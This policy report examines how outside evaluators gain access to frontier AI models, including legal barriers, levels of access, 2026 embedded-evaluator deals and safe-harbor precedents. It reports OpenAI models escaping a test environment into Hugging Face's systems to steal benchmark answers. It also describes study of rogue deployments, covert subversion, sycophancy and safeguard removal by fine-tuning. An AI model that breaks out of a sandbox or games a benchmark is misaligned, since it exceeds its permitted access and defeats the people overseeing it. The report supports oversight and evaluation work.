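# Access for outside researchers to proprietary AI systems: can it rest on norms, or does it need law?

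## What are outside researchers asking for, and what lets a company refuse?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a few companies own most of them. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model by computing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it stores on servers it controls. Customers send requests through a chat window or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), and receive answers but not the weights. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download those models and examine their internals. But competition has made companies more restrictive about their data and designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

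Academics outside AI companies want to know whether a model discriminates or deceives its users, and safety organisations want to know whether it could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Proposals for letting them check range from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves systems before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also lists schemes for placing outsiders inside the companies. All of these proposals depend on someone granting access.

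A safety tester can buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer, but every test of a hosted model runs on the company's machines. The company can log each query, slow it down, block it, close the account that sent it, or change the model version halfway through a study. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that outsiders need the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get anything beyond inputs, outputs and visible behaviour.

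### Four laws behind the closed door

Possession of the servers does most of the excluding. Four bodies of law back it up.

Trade secrecy protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret, and lets the owner sue people who steal or leak it. Weights, training data and training methods can all qualify. Careless sharing can forfeit the protection, which gives a company a reason to limit what it shares. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says that companies resist auditors mainly on grounds of trade secrets and privacy. The worry has some basis, because even ordinary API access is enough to extract training data or work out features of a model's design.

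Terms of service are the contract a user accepts on opening an account. They can forbid bypassing a model's safety mechanisms and cap the number of queries, which rules out much of safety researchers' work. If a company thinks a user has broken the terms, it can close the account without going to court.

Computer-misuse law, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 in the United States, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorization. Because the company decides who may use its servers, a researcher who works around a ban or a login has to worry about prosecution as well as losing their account.

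Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 also forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, nobody opposed renewing the exemption for good-faith security research, according to the final rule on Justia (2024). Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI models, and supporters wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs.

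The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, agreed that the research mattered but recommended refusal. The researchers had complained about revocable accounts, query limits and terms of service. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she found that all of these come from the platforms' control of their own services and would remain even without the lock rule. So for hosted models, the lock rule probably matters least of the four obstacles, at least on the evidence of 2024, and terms of service matter a great deal.

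None of these laws requires a company to keep researchers out. A company that wants to give a researcher access can sign a confidentiality agreement and issue a login the same day.

### How deep access can go

What an outsider can find out about an AI system depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference, takes its terms for kinds of access from software testing and adds a category of its own.

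*Black-box access* means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. An auditor with this access can run standard tests, try to bypass the model's safeguards, and compare its answers to different kinds of user. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but finding none proves little, because nobody can try every possible input to a language model. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The tester also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a separate filter.

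*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. *White-box access* gives testers everything, including the weights, the activations (intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). A white-box tester can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward failure, while a black-box tester has to guess. Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Often the ability was only hidden, since researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safeguards by training it on a small number of harmful examples.

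Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate the difference between query access and access to a model's activations. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can hardly pander to them. This is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than a set of conversations in which no pandering was found.

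*Outside-the-box access* covers source code, documentation, training data, records of how the company trained the model, and the results of its internal tests. This material lets an outsider trace a problem to a decision somebody made. Researchers who could read widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that earlier reviewers had overlooked. Employees can also provide information. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

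The most extensive form of access is *employee-level access*, in which an outsider can use the same systems and data, and consult the same colleagues, as company staff who do comparable risk work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive something close to this, as evaluators embedded in the company. The argument for this much access is that tests of a finished model miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that the risk depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

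One example of deep access is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement no one could have reached with only an API key.

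*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and time to work as separate dimensions of access. Companies limit time most visibly. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with four days of full white-box access may learn less than one who can only query the model but has two months to do it.

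Deeper access also doesn't always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. When the task was to measure a classifier's bias between two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals. When the task was to catch a developer swapping in false answers, access to the internals was decisive. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer helped a lot and further layers added little. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about searches for dangerous abilities in a frontier model. They do suggest that how much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit.

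In practice, most outsiders never have that argument. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reported in April that companies still typically limit external evaluators to black-box queries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes even this access as dependent on the developer's discretion.

### Being left alone and being let in

Debates about access tend to run two demands together.

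One demand is for *protection for testing*, meaning that researchers would not be sued or have their accounts banned for examining what they can already reach. Weiss's copyright petition made part of this demand. He wanted the law to stop treating a certain kind of probing as an offence, but he did not ask any company to show him anything. Proposals for a safe harbor, a promise of protection to researchers who follow stated conditions, also fall into this category. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes the risk these proposals respond to, which is that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats.

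The other is a *right of entry*, which would give the owner a duty to provide access. METR's proposal of summer 2026 shows what such a right would have to cover. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR then called for independent investigations of serious incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had no legal claim to this access, which a right of entry would require the company to provide.

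To protect testing, a company only has to refrain from suing or banning the researchers, and it can make that promise to thousands of people at once. A right of entry requires the company to act, because letting people in takes staff time, secure machines and somebody to decide who qualifies. Charnock and colleagues count this strain on internal capacity as one of the two main difficulties with wider access, along with the risk of leaks, though they think companies can manage both.

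Researchers could win one of these demands without the other. Even full protection for testing would not let them examine a system's internals, and giving a few accredited evaluators that access would not protect a graduate student whose account the company closes for testing its system.

### What happens when the company says nothing

A default rule settles what happens when nobody has decided otherwise. In inheritance law, for example, if a person dies without a will, the estate goes to relatives in a fixed order. People can depart from a default, but it matters a lot who has to make the effort to do so.

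Today, outside researchers need a company's permission to access its frontier models, and the company may agree, bargain, decline or not reply. The alternative is access by default, in which a qualified researcher gets in unless the company gives an accepted reason to refuse.

Under the closed default, OpenAI owed nobody an investigation, and it set the terms of the one it allowed. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR had said that a full investigation might take weeks or months. OpenAI did not have to justify giving the investigators less than METR wanted, because under this default any access was more than it owed.

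Under a default of access, the same request would stand in full until OpenAI objected to some part of it, because the investigators are qualified. If OpenAI said the main model was too dangerous to query from outside, the investigators could offer to query it on OpenAI's own machines. If the training data contained personal information, OpenAI could run the search itself and share the counts. Some objections might remain, but OpenAI would have to put each one on the record with a reason, and silence or delay would favour the investigators.

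Even when access is the default, a company can still refuse every request if "commercially sensitive" always counts as an accepted reason.

### Norm, contract, statute

Either default needs something to hold it up, and there are three candidates.

A *norm* is a shared expectation that people keep because others will think worse of them, or stop cooperating with them, if they don't. A company's public promise counts as a norm when no court or regulator can compel the company to keep it. Norms can make access the default if refusing comes to look like having something to hide, but they can also support keeping systems closed. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that black-box audits were becoming the norm, and that such norms tend to persist and then be adopted in regulation. Industry has encouraged this one. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to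 check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. The weakness of a norm is that the company can stop following it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, as an evaluator, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke at will.

A *contract* binds the parties who sign it, and a court can enforce it. Terms of service are contracts that support the closed default. A signed agreement that guarantees an evaluator six months of access, with damages if the company ends it early, would support the open default, but only for that evaluator.

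A *statute* binds companies whether or not they agree. Computer-misuse law and section 1201 are statutes that help companies refuse access. A statute could also require developers to admit accredited auditors. Contracts and statutes both make an arrangement enforceable, meaning that someone other than the owner can compel access or that refusal carries a penalty. How useful that access is depends on how the contract or statute is written. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges its scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

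## What access do AI companies now give the evaluators they invite?

By the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company and see material that no customer sees. Their chief executives publicly promised this access in September, and the companies turned the promises into agreements over the next two months. Some of the agreements are much narrower than the promises.

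### How outside testing worked before

Companies had let outsiders test unreleased models for years. OpenAI says its own practice began with GPT-4, when it gave independent testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before release. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for its skill at cyberattacks and its tendency to deceive, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed its outside testers as METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. The government institutes took part by agreement, as the nonprofits did.

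Most of this testing happened shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

METR ran a broader evaluation in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers), and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against serious attempts to stop it.

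None of the four companies in that pilot could block the public report. METR counts this as progress, since earlier deals had required it to submit some reports for approval. But a company could quit silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out when it disliked the results.

### The promises of September

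In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down. As part of his plan, every frontier company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage that SE Gyges quotes, the team's job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared these outsiders to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for anyone else.

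Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding outsiders.

The evaluators answered within a week. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for this kind of work, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed as well, so some of the people asking for good terms worked for organisations that stood to benefit from them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

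1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, describe their access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact, but only for a limited time and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
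4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators should get the access that senior staff have when they do comparable risk work, including private conversations with colleagues. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The signatories wanted conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced". They cited AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum terms of an evaluation, as an example of a start. Evaluators that adopt it can report how a project's terms compare with the standard, so readers can see what the company allowed. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 makes bad terms easier to spot, but it can't require companies to improve them.

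Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own list. It named four areas for outsiders to work on and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Anthropic, which signed it, summarises the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is a norm, because it lists things companies "should" do, with no penalty for failing to do them and nobody to enforce them. It is vaguer than the norm Amodei and Altman had already set, since a company can "partner" with an evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access.

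Apollo Research, which hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, was enthusiastic about the pledges. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, it warned that the scheme might "not amount to much" if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It said that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and that it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings,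 but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

OpenAI's turn came on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
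- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success without doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks from early December.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a test of the company's monitoring systems.
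- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the letter's conditions with the published terms of three of these arrangements.

| | The letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
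|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems, data, tools and spaces that senior risk staff use | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams use them | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Staff and duration | Several organisations; no set period | Six people; Amodei's pledge was for "ongoing" access | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves each person |
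| Who picks the questions | Evaluators may choose any reasonable method | METR carries out its own risk assessments | Four agreed claims about subversion | An agreed subject; Transluce may add some of its own tests |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for listed interests only | Set categories, which Anthropic applies; no veto | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
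| Staff conversations | Candid and one to one | About 15 interviews for METR's November report | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must confirm what they say, or Apollo must establish it independently | Not on the list of access |
| Describing the limits | Full openness about access and terms | METR may disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | Apollo may explain its conditions and any refusal to confirm | Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
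| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits; secure funding | METR took no payment for its November report | A process for disputes | No payment; disputes can go to a board committee |

The bottom row is the weakest. Evaluators who take no money have no fee to lose, and a complaints process is better than none, but neither is a promise that the company won't sue or end the arrangement after a harsh report.

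The OpenAI agreements also vary in how much freedom they give the evaluator. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and can change them. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will also study at least one internal-only model, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction matters because risks can arise while a model is still internal, which Apollo counts among its main reasons for embedding. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with formal authority over the company will read it.

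OpenAI can refuse Transluce access without giving a reason, but Transluce can publish a list of the refusals. That right is probably the closest these documents come to making access the default.

### What METR learned from inside

The OpenAI pilots have barely begun, so almost all the evidence about what this kind of access produces comes from METR's work on Anthropic. METR did that work under several sets of terms within one year.

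On October 20, METR published an old-style review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access announced on October 15. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

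METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outside readers would conclude from the public evidence.

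In the second, much deeper project, METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

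METR's central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of running the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

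METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. He adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so even the deepest examination so far covered less than many employees can presumably see.

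Access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, but they give rather different impressions, and only someone who had seen both could object.

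### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's verdict on acceleration, but it opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

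METR was as open about the redactions as its terms allowed. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on hidden material. But some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

METR's November reports describe a right to redact *any* non-public information, which is broader than the set categories of sensitive information Anthropic had spoken of on October 15. The difference may be because the work started in August, before Amodei's pledge. No published report of this depth has yet shown that the categories work in practice.

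METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where competent people might disagree.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, had described this problem six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can tell which evaluators are good, and a company finds it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra allows that redactions will always leave gaps, but when the company removes most of the best evidence,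 this check becomes very weak.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can't learn everything from documents, and they learn a lot from talking to staff. In October, OpenAI gave its staff reason to wonder how freely they could talk.

On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his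 job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the firings as proof that it is dangerous to let AI companies regulate themselves, in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI could have had good grounds for the firings, since a company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about how staff do it.

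But the effect on access doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, fewer of them will volunteer what they know. In its letter, written three weeks before, the Forum asked companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and to allow candid conversations with staff, but it didn't ask for protection for the employees who take part.

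OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, five weeks later, put tighter controls on staff conversations than those envisaged in the letter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee worried about their own manager would therefore have reason to hesitate before talking to Apollo.

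### Did the promises shrink?

OpenAI's outside evaluators have less access than its employees, at least for now. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff message each other. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" under those rules. These limits matter because staff can tell an evaluator what it has failed to ask about, which it can't learn from an agreed list of documents.

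OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. They can also ask the company for a formal statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

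A short pilot is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong when outsiders start work inside a company that guards its secrets. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this one with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives broader and deeper access. However, they have not settled the details, and nobody outside OpenAI can make the company go through with it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should be glad that OpenAI invited credible partners to do valuable work when nobody was forcing it to, but should also say clearly that this isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and did not mention the pledge of September 12. He reads this as an apparent retreat from the stronger promise. If he is right, the accord made things slightly worse,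 because it gave OpenAI an easier promise to say it had kept.

### Can an invited examiner be a tough one?

The company chooses who examines it and can choose someone else next time, which strengthens every other criticism of these arrangements.

SE Gyges wrote in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and cited personal ties first. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with connections like these would often have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. Two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks does look like too few for one of the most complicated companies in the world.

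Financial dependence is the more familiar worry. METR and Transluce address it fairly well by taking no payment from the company for the work, though both rely on it for computing. OpenAI's rules for assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz says its project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, but he leaves readers to judge its motives. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values independence. However, the Forum's first condition rules out other significant business with the company, and an evaluator that mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers may not meet it.

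An evaluator can depend on a company for its next invitation as well as for money. The best evidence of this comes from METR's account of the early 2026 pilot, where METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

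Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary good editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a more serious loss, because norms rely mostly on embarrassment, and a company that knows it will never come last in a ranking has less reason to improve.

METR, however, has a record of reporting unwelcome findings. In May it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR wrote a second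 review to match the planned changes. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original review.

An evaluator that had become too lenient would probably not have written that, or the October review. Still, in May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then accepted that the risk was low. The risk may have been low, but a very diplomatic evaluator might have written the same reports, and outsiders have no good way to tell the difference because they can't see so much of the evidence. A better test of METR's willingness to challenge Anthropic will come when METR thinks a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

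Even then, METR could only publish. The announced terms give evaluators no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails, as SE Gyges complains, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic explains the limits by saying it can't publish safety information that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Instead, an independent evaluator can see the material and give the public "reasoned conclusions" without disclosing all of it. This is a fair argument for redaction, though technical safeguards might one day reduce how much needs hiding. It is a weaker argument for keeping evaluators away from ordinary conversations with staff, since evaluators already agree to confidentiality and the company can already redact their reports.

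The companies also had reasons to act before any law required it. Amodei thinks promises to slow down need embedded evaluators to be believable, because no company will hold back for long if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. OpenAI says it wants to learn from its pilots and help establish good practice for the industry. Cotra, who speaks for neither company, gives a more convincing reason to experiment first. AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and the methods for measuring risk are immature, so she thinks the urgent task is to produce evidence that people could later use to write standards. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

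Both arguments support voluntary access only as a starting point. Anthropic seems to accept this, as it has set a target of December 15 for a proposal on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

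## What protects researchers who test AI systems without an invitation?

A few organisations now examine Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside at the companies' invitation. Most people who test AI models use ordinary accounts. They aren't asking for office space or internal documents, but they need protection from lawsuits and account bans. Software security researchers won similar protection over about twenty years, and most proposals for AI copy it.

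### How software companies came to accept uninvited testers

People who found security flaws in other people's software used to face legal threats. In 2001 a music-industry group threatened legal action against the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, whose team had defeated its copy-protection technology, and the team withdrew a paper from a conference. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order that stopped three MIT students from giving a talk on flaws in its fare system.

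The threats didn't fix the flaws. A researcher could still take a program apart at home, then publish a flaw under a false name or sell it, so a company that scared off honest testers risked hearing about its flaws from someone less honest. Some organizations instead offered rewards for finding flaws, known as *bug bounties*. Netscape did this for its web browser in 1995, Google began in 2010, and in 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its public websites.

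Behind most bounties stands a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, a public document that tells strangers how they may test an organisation's systems. Suppose a student notices that changing one digit in the web address of an airline booking brings up another passenger's ticket. Under a typical policy, this happens next:

1. The student checks the scope, which is the list of systems the airline lets people test. If the list includes the booking site but leaves out crew scheduling, the student stays away from crew scheduling.
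2. The student follows the conduct rules. These usually allow enough testing to prove that the flaw exists, and forbid copying data or disrupting the service.
3. The student reports the flaw to the address in the policy and keeps it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the airline fixes it.
4. In return, the airline promises not to sue. It may also pay a bounty.

The promise in the last step is a safe harbor, and it has more legal force than most corporate promises. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access "without authorization", and the owner of a system can authorise whoever it likes. Once a company has publicly authorised research within its policy, it will struggle to persuade a court that a researcher who followed the policy acted without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act works similarly, because it forbids bypassing a digital lock without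 the copyright owner's authority. A voluntary statement therefore gives researchers a legal defence, at least for work done while the statement was in force.

Companies also benefit from the promise. *Safe Harbor*, a guide from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, notes that some privacy laws treat authorised and unauthorised access differently, so the statement may help a company show that a researcher's access was not a reportable data breach. HackerOne lists General Motors, John Deere and the UK Ministry of Defence among the organisations that provide safe harbor. HackerOne sells these programmes and so has an interest in calling them standard practice, but its list suggests that the custom has spread well beyond software firms.

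Protection for people who report security flaws has never been universal. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened a reporter with prosecution for revealing that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers, even though the newspaper had held the story until the state could fix the problem.

### What the government added

The federal government mostly backed a practice that already existed. In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies for their own systems within 180 days. The policies had to include a commitment not to pursue legal action over good-faith research.

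In May 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the policy's definition of such research. The researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still bring a civil suit, and a later administration can rewrite the policy.

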